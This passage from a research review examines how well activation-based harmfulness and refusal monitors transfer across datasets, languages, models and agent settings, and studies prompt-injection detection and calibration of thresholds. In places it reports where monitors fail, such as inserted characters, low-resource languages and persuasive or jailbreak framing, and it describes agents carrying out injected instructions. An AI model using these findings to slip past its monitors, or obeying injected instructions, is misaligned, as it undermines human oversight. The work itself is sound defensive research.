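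The benefit of adding activations to a text monitor varies by task. On a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, with thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, Gao found that adding activations to a text classifier raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, adding them to a stronger text-based monitor brought no clear gain. The text baseline should therefore be strong, because a weak one can make almost any activation readout look valuable.

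### Hard negatives

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tests whether harmfulness probes trained in English work in nine other languages. Its easy test contrasts harmful requests from AdvBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca. Its hard test uses XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. A separate probe was trained for each test, using only English examples. The table gives the AUROC for some of the languages.

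| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Amharic, the probe seems to work almost perfectly with easy negatives but is close to guessing with hard ones. Prompt length may explain part of the difference, since length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy English test and 0.534 on the hard one. Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same when Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, yet AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

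The comparison is less controlled than its title suggests. The two tests differ in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones, and the probes read different layers, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. Balani and Panda also describe XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as safe requests, probably by mistake, since their counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

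In a stricter test of a training-free readout, Schwarz (2026, *The Entanglement Wall*) computed difference-in-means directions from AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, then applied them to 70 matched pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair shared a topic and had a similar form, but only one asked for harmful help. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. Thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of harmful source prompts still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

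The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a set of hard negatives for one detector can be easy for another. Two text classifiers did even worse on the matched pairs, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567, so the activations carried over some information that isn't in word patterns.

Matched examples can also improve a detector. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) pairs attacks with clean twins that have the same position and tool output but no injected instruction. A standard probe reached a median AUROC of 0.87 across six models, yet flagged 80% of the clean twins. A different classifier flagged 59%, and adding matched negatives to its training data lowered that to 17%.

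### Exposure to an attack and commitment to the act

For AI agents, even a carefully chosen set of harmless examples can leave the meaning of a score unclear. Suppose an agent reads an email containing an instruction to delete a file, which it may obey or ignore. A monitor that detects the instruction has detected the attack, but its score may not predict what the agent will do.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes exposure, where the injected instruction is in the agent's context, from commitment, where the agent goes on to make the unsafe tool call. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on 280 office tasks from AgentDojo. In 40 cases there was no attack, in 99 the agent saw an attack but did not make the unsafe call, and in 141 it made the call. The monitors read activations from the two steps before the action.

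Sinha first built a monitor the usual way, by contrasting the unsafe cases with all the others. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases in advance, but also all 99 attacked cases that stayed safe. Its AUROC was 1.000 for exposure and 0.672 for commitment among attacked cases. Sinha then rebuilt the monitors using only attacked cases, so that exposure could not distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones, and tested them on new attack wording and on a different set of tasks.

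| Monitor built on attacked cases only | Original tasks, cross-validated | Held-out attack templates | Held-out travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean readout | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| TF-IDF text classifier | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Same model asked to predict its action | 0.615 | 0.442 | 0.641 |

The class-mean readout scores an activation by its relative distance from the two class averages. It did much worse than the logistic probe on the original tasks but kept its AUROC when the attack wording changed, while the probe's fell almost to chance. One plausible reason is that the probe had more freedom to fit details of the original attacks. This is encouraging for training-free readouts, but the evidence is thin. The held-out templates produced only 33 unsafe cases and the travel tasks 15, and Sinha picked the class-mean readout as the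 main monitor after seeing these results. The text classifier also did slightly better on the new templates.

The class-mean readout would make a poor gate even on the original tasks. At a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe cases, it flagged 62.6% of attacked cases that stayed safe, compared with 34.3% for the logistic probe.

Sinha found that the usual contrast produced a monitor for exposure in Qwen, but the same procedure gave different results in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, the resulting direction detected both exposure (AUROC 0.957) and commitment (0.785). In Mistral-7B, it detected commitment (0.835) but ranked exposure backwards (0.282). Repeating the procedure in a new model can therefore produce a readout for a different property, and a single overall AUROC would not reveal the change.

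### Ranking survives a shift that ruins a threshold

Suppose prompts in a new dataset are longer, and this adds the same amount to every score. In the example below, an operator set the threshold at 7 using the original data.

| Dataset | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | Flagged at threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3, 5 | 9, 11, 13 | 1.0 | All harmful, no harmless |
| Shifted up by 7 | 8, 10, 12 | 16, 18, 20 | 1.0 | Everything |
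| Shifted down by 7 | −6, −4, −2 | 2, 4, 6 | 1.0 | Nothing |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays perfect within each dataset even though the gate becomes useless. The direction still works, and a few labelled examples from the new data would be enough to choose a better threshold, such as 14 for the dataset that shifted up.

Pooling datasets can hide this problem or create a different one. Pooling the original data with the upward-shifted data gives an AUROC of 0.92, because some harmless prompts in one dataset score higher than harmful prompts in the other. Sinha saw the same effect with his two held-out sets. The class-mean readout's AUROC was 0.724 on the pooled data, lower than on either set alone. Researchers should report AUROC for each dataset as well as for the pool.

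In practice, the right threshold varies between datasets. Fomin found that the best threshold on the probe's probability scale ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations (WildChat) flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of those from another (LMSYS).

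### Why a good AUROC can still mean a bad gate

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate catches 90% of harmful requests while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, the gate catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are correct. If the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%, as in the worst case between WildChat and LMSYS, that share would fall to about 2%.

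Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real use does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Even so, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from widely used agent monitors were on safe runs.

A direction can have a high AUROC and still fail completely at low false-alarm rates. If every harmful prompt scores above 92% of harmless prompts but below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92. Yet any threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts is higher than every harmful score, so the gate flags no harmful prompts.

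Gao found a real case with almost the same numbers. A monitor on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether Qwen2.5-7B would carry out an injected instruction. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Part of the problem was that the threshold was too strict for the test data, since the monitor raised no false alarms either. For other monitors in the same experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms were too loose and allowed between 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample was small, with two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

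A monitor with a higher AUROC can be a worse gate. In an exploratory test on refusal prediction, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

Researchers can compare detectors fairly by setting each one's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. At a rate of 3.0%, for instance, Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of attacks hidden in documents and emails, while the text-based safety model LlamaGuard caught 27.4%. But LlamaGuard caught more of the plainly harmful requests (97.4% against 63.9%). *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also matches false-alarm rates to compare harm monitors with the model's own refusals.

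### How much data a threshold needs

An operator can set a threshold at the highest score among harmless examples from the new setting. With too few examples, this threshold may be much too low. If more than 5% of all harmless inputs would exceed it, the chance that a sample of m examples included none of them is at most 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at m = 59. Gao therefore gives 59 independent harmless examples as the minimum for 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%. A 1% limit needs 299 examples at the same confidence.

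Ten rewrites of one request do not count as ten independent examples. Even 59 independent examples do not measure how many harmful inputs the gate will catch, and the guarantee no longer holds if the inputs change. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates a web browser, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless task templates to calibrate it. Gao set no threshold because these were too few to support even a 10% limit.

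Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. CAST and the gate from Bosco and Srinivasan score each prompt once, but an agent monitor may run before every action. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has about a 40% chance of at least one. If an alarm stops the whole task, the operator has to measure false alarms per task.

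An acceptable average may also hide poor results for one group of cases. In the AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, the workplace chat program.

### Testing control

Showing that a transferred direction can steer the target model requires causal evidence from that model. The basic experiment runs the same prompts with no steering, with the native direction, with the transferred direction and with several random directions of the same length at the same layer. Suppose the model refuses 80% of harmful prompts with the native direction, 65% with the transferred one and 30% with random ones. The transferred direction has recovered (65 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 70%, of the native direction's effect. The calculation subtracts the random result because any large enough push can disturb a model and change how often it refuses.

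An orthogonal control is a more demanding test. Researchers remove the part of the transferred vector that lies along the native direction, rescale the remainder to the original length, and steer with it. If the effect is just as strong, the component shared with the native direction can't explain it. Researchers can also check against a vector computed from shuffled labels.

Besides measuring refusal rates, a test of transfer has to include harmless prompts, because a vector that makes the model refuse everything would otherwise look excellent. It also has to measure coherence separately, because a judge model may count broken text as compliance, as Bosco and Srinivasan's did. These controls can show that an apparent success was a failure, as they did in a cross-model study of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow task.

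## Does a direction found on one dataset work on another in the same model?

A direction computed from one collection of harmful requests usually ranks plainly harmful requests above harmless ones in other collections too, within the same model. It does much worse when the harmless requests share a topic with the harmful ones, and a direction for one kind of harm can work poorly for another. Detection at low false-alarm rates gets worse before ranking does. Some of the evidence on these harder cases comes from trained probes, so it applies only indirectly to training-free directions.

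### New collections of harmful requests

The easiest test keeps the task the same and changes where the prompts come from. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* computed directions from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions in Alpaca. The test data included unused requests from both datasets, as well as 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families.

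The study first removed the punctuation at the end of every prompt. AdvBench requests all end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions almost never do, so a classifier that checked only for final punctuation separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests have no final punctuation, so a direction that detected only the full stop would have been useless on them.

The study compared the difference in means with two optimised directions. The first, Soft-AUC, starts from the difference in means and adjusts it by gradient ascent so that harmful prompts outscore harmless ones as often as possible. The second is optimised similarly but scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and the direction. The study also included baselines that used no harmful examples, such as a random vector and the direction along which harmless activations vary most.

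| Direction | Training-free | Mean AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Soft-AUC | No | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Optimised angle | No | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Main axis of harmless variation | Yes | 0.665 | Under 5% in every model |
| Random vector | Yes | 0.641 | 3.2% |

These are averages over the 12 models on the combined test data. The random vectors score above 0.5 because the study reversed the sign of any baseline that ranked prompts backwards. The study's list of contributions gives 0.982 for the difference in means, but that is the Soft-AUC score.

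The next table breaks down the AUROC by dataset. The figures for the difference in means are averages of the study's per-model results.

| Harmful requests | Difference in means, against Alpaca | Soft-AUC, against Alpaca | Difference in means, against XSTest | Soft-AUC, against XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (unused requests) | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
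| JailbreakBench | 0.951 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.975 |

With Alpaca as the harmless set, new harmful requests lowered the AUROC of the difference in means by about 0.04. The lowest AUROC for any one model was 0.913, on HarmBench. Despite their alarming wording, XSTest's harmless prompts were easier to tell apart from harmful requests than Alpaca's were, so they were a weak test of these directions.

Detection at a low false-alarm rate dropped more. With Alpaca as the harmless set and 1% false alarms, the Soft-AUC direction caught 86.7% of AdvBench requests, 65.0% of JailbreakBench requests and 59.6% of HarmBench requests. These thresholds were set on the test data, so a threshold carried over from the original data could do worse.

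Results for the difference in means also varied a lot between models. On the combined test data, it caught between 53.0% and 86.9% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. More data would probably not have helped much, since its performance levelled off at about 50 examples per class.

Two text-based safety models did better on the same data. WildGuard (7 billion parameters) flagged 99.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) flagged 93.2%. ShieldGemma (9 billion) flagged only 30.4%. The main advantage of a direction is speed. Scoring a prompt added about 4 milliseconds to a run the model was already making, while the text-based models took 50 to 90 milliseconds.

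### Changing how the activations are read

The study also compared four extraction protocols. Each protocol uses either the raw request or the request wrapped in the chat template, and takes either the activation at the last token or the highest value of each coordinate over the request's tokens (max-pooling). The main results used raw requests and max-pooling because base models have no chat template.

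The table gives the average results of the Soft-AUC direction in the four instruction-tuned models.

| Protocol | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw request, last token | 0.972 | 69.3% |
| Raw request, max-pooling | 0.984 | 81.3% |
| Chat template, last token | 0.993 | 90.8% |

The chat template raised detection by more than 20 points when the program read the last token. The difference in means also worked well at the template's last token, with an average AUROC of 0.991.

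The study then applied directions computed under one protocol to activations extracted under another, using chat-formatted prompts throughout. The difference-in-means direction from last-token activations scored 0.940 on max-pooled activations. A Soft-AUC direction from max-pooled activations scored 0.983 on last-token activations, compared with 0.990 on max-pooled ones. Both transfers worked even though the directions from the two protocols are nearly orthogonal.

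The choice of direction still matters, because under a single protocol most of the usable signal lay along the difference in means. When the study removed that direction from the raw, max-pooled activations and optimised a new one on what remained, AUROC fell to an average of 0.598. In Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, the new direction performed close to chance.

Layers chosen on easy data were not always the best for new data. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model, validation on AdvBench and Alpaca selected layer 22, where the difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.964 and caught 64.2% of harmful prompts in the full test. At layer 10, which the same procedure selected for the base model, the difference in means reached 0.987 and caught 82.1%. In Qwen2.5, AUROC was below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 but reached 0.975 at layer 22. In the other families, most layers worked about equally well.

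### Base, instruction-tuned and refusal-stripped versions

For each of the four families, the study tested a base model, its instruction-tuned version and a refusal-stripped version. The base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to act as an assistant and to refuse some requests. Users made the refusal-stripped versions by removing the refusal direction from the instruction-tuned model's weights, following Arditi and colleagues.

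The table shows the results of applying the base model's difference in means to the instruction-tuned version. Native results use a direction computed in the instruction-tuned model at the same layer.

| Family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC, transferred / native | Caught at 1% false alarms, transferred / native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 / 0.975 | 59.7% / 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 / 0.987 | 81.5% / 82.1% |
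| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 / 0.988 | 75.4% / 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 / 0.979 | 17.5% / 75.1% |

In Gemma, the transferred direction still ranked most prompts correctly but was almost useless for detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Transfer from the instruction-tuned model back to the base model gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.888 and 17.9% detection. Directions found in each Gemma model worked well in that same model, so instruction tuning had changed the signal's direction without removing the signal. The study does not establish why this happened in Gemma and not in the other families.

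Directions found in the instruction-tuned model also worked in the refusal-stripped version in all four families, with an AUROC at most 0.003 below that of the stripped model's native direction. Harmfulness therefore stayed readable along nearly the same direction after the model had lost much of its ability to refuse. The study also reports that the two versions' native scores differ by at most 0.003, but its per-model results show a larger gap in Qwen2.5, where the AUROC of the difference-in-means direction fell from 0.975 to 0.961.

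Larger Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, gave similar results. The base model's direction lost at most 0.008 AUROC when applied to the instruction-tuned version, although the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 9.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter model. All these tests used single requests in plain English, with no jailbreaks.

### Harmless requests on the same topic

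Schwarz used much the same method, with raw requests, max-pooling and 100 examples per class from AdvBench and Alpaca, and tested it on pairs of requests about the same topic. The models were larger, with up to 32 billion parameters. As the earlier results showed, AUROC fell sharply on the main set of 70 pairs, and the original thresholds blocked most of the harmless requests.

The per-model results show how much of the problem a new threshold could fix. Schwarz kept the same direction, chose a threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The error in the last column averages the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked, so guessing would give 50%.

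| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Error with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 22.9% |

The harmful request usually outscored its own harmless partner, but no single threshold separated the two classes well. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the topic has a large effect on the score and the requested action has a small one:

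| Topic | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitive | 4 | 5 |
| Alarming | 7 | 8 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in every pair, but across all nine possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request, it scores higher in only six, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A threshold of 1.5 catches all the harmful requests but also blocks two of the three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 7.5 lets every harmless request through but misses two of the three harmful ones.

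The result held up on three further sets totaling 380 pairs. AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad data in every model, and the original thresholds blocked between 46.5% and 100% of the harmless requests. Before running the test, Schwarz set criteria for calling the failure an "entanglement wall", including minimum losses in ranking and a minimum error after recalibration. Three of the five models met all the criteria on the main set, while the two Qwen models gave mixed results.

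Fitting the readout by logistic regression on the same 200 prompts did not solve the problem, although it raised AUROC on the main set to between 0.799 and 0.893. At thresholds chosen by the same rule, it blocked only 1.4% to 7.1% of the harmless requests, whereas the difference in means had blocked too many, but it caught only 42.9% to 67.1% of the harmful ones.

A different training-free readout, the whitened difference in means, did better. Schwarz computed it from 3,008 labelled requests in 43 categories, which covered a much wider range of harmful and harmless topics than the original 200 prompts. It gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each class. Computing it requires an estimate of that variation as well as the two class averages, but no optimisation.

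In the three models tested, the whitened readout reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the main set and ranked every matched pair correctly. Schwarz set the readout's thresholds on separate requests from the 43 categories, not on the matched pairs. On the main set, the readout caught 94.3% to 97.1% of the harmful requests and blocked 15.7% to 25.7% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, it caught 80.6% to 90.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 5.1% to 14.0% of the harmless ones.

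This is a large improvement, but it isn't clear what caused it because Schwarz changed the source data, the prompt format, the way of averaging over tokens and the formula all at once. The results may also be somewhat optimistic because Schwarz chose this readout for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. Even so, averaging can work better than the poor results of the simple difference in means suggested.

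They were not a limit on the activations either. Activation classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs from the main set, and those trained on the main set scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. But a text classifier trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, and adding activation scores to text-based models did not measurably improve them. The pairs therefore contained wording clues that a classifier could use once it had suitable examples.

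The pairs are also artificial, since language models wrote them. Nobody independently repeated Schwarz's manual labelling. An automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels for individual requests, but agreed that the two requests in a pair had a similar form only 72.1% of the time. The results show that the directions can fail on same-topic requests, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

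### From safety refusals to knowledge refusals

Models also refuse questions for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when they don't know the answer or when the question is about something that doesn't exist. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a readout for one kind of refusal works on the other.

They built 213 groups of four prompts. Each group has one prompt that should lead to a knowledge refusal, one that should lead to a safety refusal, and a similar but answerable version of each. For example, a request for a fictional person's phone number should lead to a knowledge refusal, while the same request about a real private individual may require a safety refusal.

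They studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the test leaves out borderline cases.

Son and colleagues computed a difference in means for each of the two kinds of refusal at the last token of the prompt. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.699 and 0.794, so they were related but not the same. They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this adds little to the cosine, since even perpendicular unit vectors would each have a component of 0.71 along that line.

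The transfer test used trained probes instead of the mean directions. A probe trained on safety refusals was tested on separating knowledge refusals from their answerable counterparts, and vice versa. The table gives the accuracy for each model at the layer where the mean directions were most similar.

| Model | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
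|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 81.8% | 84.7% | 94.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama, further trained | 83.4% | 85.4% | 96.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen | 81.6% | 80.5% | 96.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen, further trained | 85.8% | 84.7% | 96.2% | 59.7% |
| Gemma | 85.6% | 85.9% | 96.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma, further trained | 86.1% | 86.3% | 95.6% | 59.5% |

The safety probe did about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, while the knowledge probe was only a little better than guessing on safety refusals. Part of the gap arises because knowledge refusals were easier to detect. But the asymmetry remains when each probe's gain over 50% accuracy is measured as a share of the native probe's gain. The safety probe achieved 66% to 80% of the native gain on knowledge refusals, and the knowledge probe achieved 24% to 39% on safety refusals.

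Son and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to a shared refusal signal that safety refusals depend on more heavily. If so, their probe for knowledge refusals relied on something more specific, such as uncertainty about the facts. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models and in a separate set of matched prompts derived from XSTest. However, these figures are accuracies, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the knowledge probe's poor result.

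The mean directions were more interchangeable when used for control. When Son and colleagues added either direction to the activations on answerable prompts, refusals generally increased. The effect was large for both directions and both kinds of prompt in the further-trained Llama, moderate in the corresponding Qwen model and small in Gemma. In Llama at least, steering with the knowledge direction could cause refusals on safety-related prompts, even though a probe for knowledge refusals detected refusals poorly on those prompts.

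### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

The shift is larger for AI agents, whose actions can be unsafe even when nothing in the conversation sounds harmful. For example, if a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment may be unsafe even with the right recipient and amount, because the user never authorised it.

Jiao and Anderson tested whether one direction could detect both this kind of problem and openly harmful content. For unsafe tool use, they used pairs of agent transcripts with the same messages and final actions, which differed only in that one transcript's tool description had some information removed. For harmful content, they used pairs with the same scenario and tools, in which only one transcript contained something harmful. They computed a difference in means at the last token for each kind of harm.

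In two general-purpose models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of harm stayed near zero through most layers. To check whether noisy estimates caused this, the researchers split the pairs for each kind of harm in half and computed a direction from each half. The two halves gave similar directions, with cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. The estimates were therefore fairly stable, and the two kinds of harm had different directions.

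Jiao and Anderson then applied each direction to the other kind of harm in three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In all three, each direction ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately than pairs of its own kind. The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, which could have explained the drop, but a test within a single benchmark showed the same pattern.

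The tool-use direction was also quite specific. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the description of a tool the agent never called, the readout was close to chance. This suggests that the direction depends on the connection between the action and the tool's description, not merely on missing text. The pairs covered only one narrow form of unsafe tool use, so the direction might not work for other forms, such as the unauthorised payment.

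An obvious remedy is to include both kinds of harm in the training data, and this worked on familiar benchmarks. Jiao and Anderson trained a logistic probe on six collections of agent transcripts, then repeated the training with each collection left out in turn. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts. F1 combines precision and recall.

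| Benchmark | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 |

The two columns use somewhat different test transcripts, because the second covers each full benchmark. That probably explains little of the average drop, since AgentDoG, a guard model that Jiao and Anderson did not retrain, scored 62.3 on the first set and 61.1 on the second. The drop was small for AgentDojo and very large for TraceSafe, the source of the tool-description pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 81.6 to 58.3. With a more complex readout that combined several layers of Qwen3-4B, it fell from 86.2 to 65.7.

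The drop in macro-F1 shows that broad training data and an optimised readout were not enough to make agent monitoring reliable on a new benchmark. Each benchmark defines unsafe behaviour in its own way, so a probe may fail partly because the new labels use a different definition. The drop does not show how well a difference in means would rank the same transcripts, because these classifiers were trained and macro-F1 depends on their thresholds.

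### Changes of format and language

A direction can also work less well when the text of a request changes but its meaning stays the same. Schwarz inserted spaces or underscores into 151 matched pairs of requests and scored them with Qwen 2.5 32B. AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. When asked directly, the model still identified the harmful request in a pair about 98% of the time. Adding ordinary function words left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.821.

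The inserted characters may not fully explain the result, because the readout used only the first 64 tokens of each request. The insertions pushed every request past that limit, so the readout may have missed relevant text. The direct question included both requests in full. The result also depended on how Schwarz combined the activations, and the effect was stronger with the last token than with the maximum or average over tokens.

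Changes in wording sometimes do less damage. In Sinha's study of agents, the class-mean readout kept almost the same AUROC on new attack templates, although it was only moderately accurate to begin with. A change of language can matter more. Balani and Panda's English-trained probes performed close to chance on the hard test in Amharic. Those probes were optimised, so a difference in means might do better or worse, but the result is still a strong reason to test each language separately.

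New sources of plainly harmful English requests are a mild shift for ranking, and so is removing refusal from the model. Instruction tuning was a mild shift in three model families and a severe one in Gemma, at least at low false-alarm rates. Harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones are a severe shift for simple directions computed from broad data, though better source data and whitening recovered much of the loss. Moving to another kind of harm or to a low-resource language can also be a severe shift. A team reusing a direction on new data should therefore test it on harmless requests from the same subject area and in the same language, because success on another standard set of harmful requests is weak evidence that the direction will work in these cases.

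## When a direction works on new data, what is it reading?

A direction can rank new prompts correctly for at least three reasons. Its score may depend on a request's wording, such as violent words or phrasing common in harmful datasets. It may depend on the request's content, meaning what the user wants and whether it would cause harm. Or it may depend on whether the model is about to refuse, which the activations can reflect before the model writes anything.

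| What the score follows | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Harmless requests with alarming words | Harmful requests in polite or unusual words |
| Judgment of the content | Harmless requests that the model misunderstands | Harmful requests that the model misunderstands |
| Plan to refuse | Harmless requests that the model would refuse | Harmful requests that the model would answer |

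Standard tests rarely show whether a direction detects harmful words, a request for something harmful, or the model's refusal. A typical AdvBench prompt involves all three, so a direction based on any of them would also work on HarmBench. The difference matters for a veto, which is meant to stop harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

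The main evidence for a separate judgment comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which found that activations cluster by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last template token. The study tested this in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B using each model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. It checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones.

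The study also computed a difference in means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to Llama-3's activations made it refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%, so refusal rates alone could not show that the two directions did different things.

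To separate harmfulness from refusal, the study added a question to each instruction, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, where the normal reply is "No", adding the harmfulness direction pushed the reply towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to reply "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

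This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger the words of a refusal, but it doesn't show how the model classifies a request as harmful. If the model relied on violent words to answer the question, a direction that represented violent words could have the same effect.

### Latent Guard

The study used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at every layer, then scores a new request by comparing it with both averages:

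score(x) = (1/L) Σ [cos(hₗ, μₗ⁺) − cos(hₗ, μₗ⁻)]

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, μₗ⁺ and μₗ⁻ are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and L is the number of layers. Latent Guard uses the activation at the last token of the instruction and flags the request if the score is positive. For example, if the cosines with the harmful and harmless averages are 0.62 and 0.58 at one layer and 0.55 and 0.60 at another, the differences are 0.04 and −0.05. Their average is −0.005, so a two-layer version would not flag the request.

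At each layer, the difference equals the dot product of the activation, scaled to length one, with the fixed vector μₗ⁺/|μₗ⁺| − μₗ⁻/|μₗ⁻|. Latent Guard therefore averages the scores from a set of training-free readout directions, one for each layer.

The study tested Latent Guard mainly on prompts where the model itself behaved wrongly. Each cell gives its accuracy first, then Llama Guard 3's.

| Test prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
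|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, adversarial suffix | 100.0% / 100.0% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Harmful, persuasive framing | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Harmful, jailbreak template | 100.0% / 76.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
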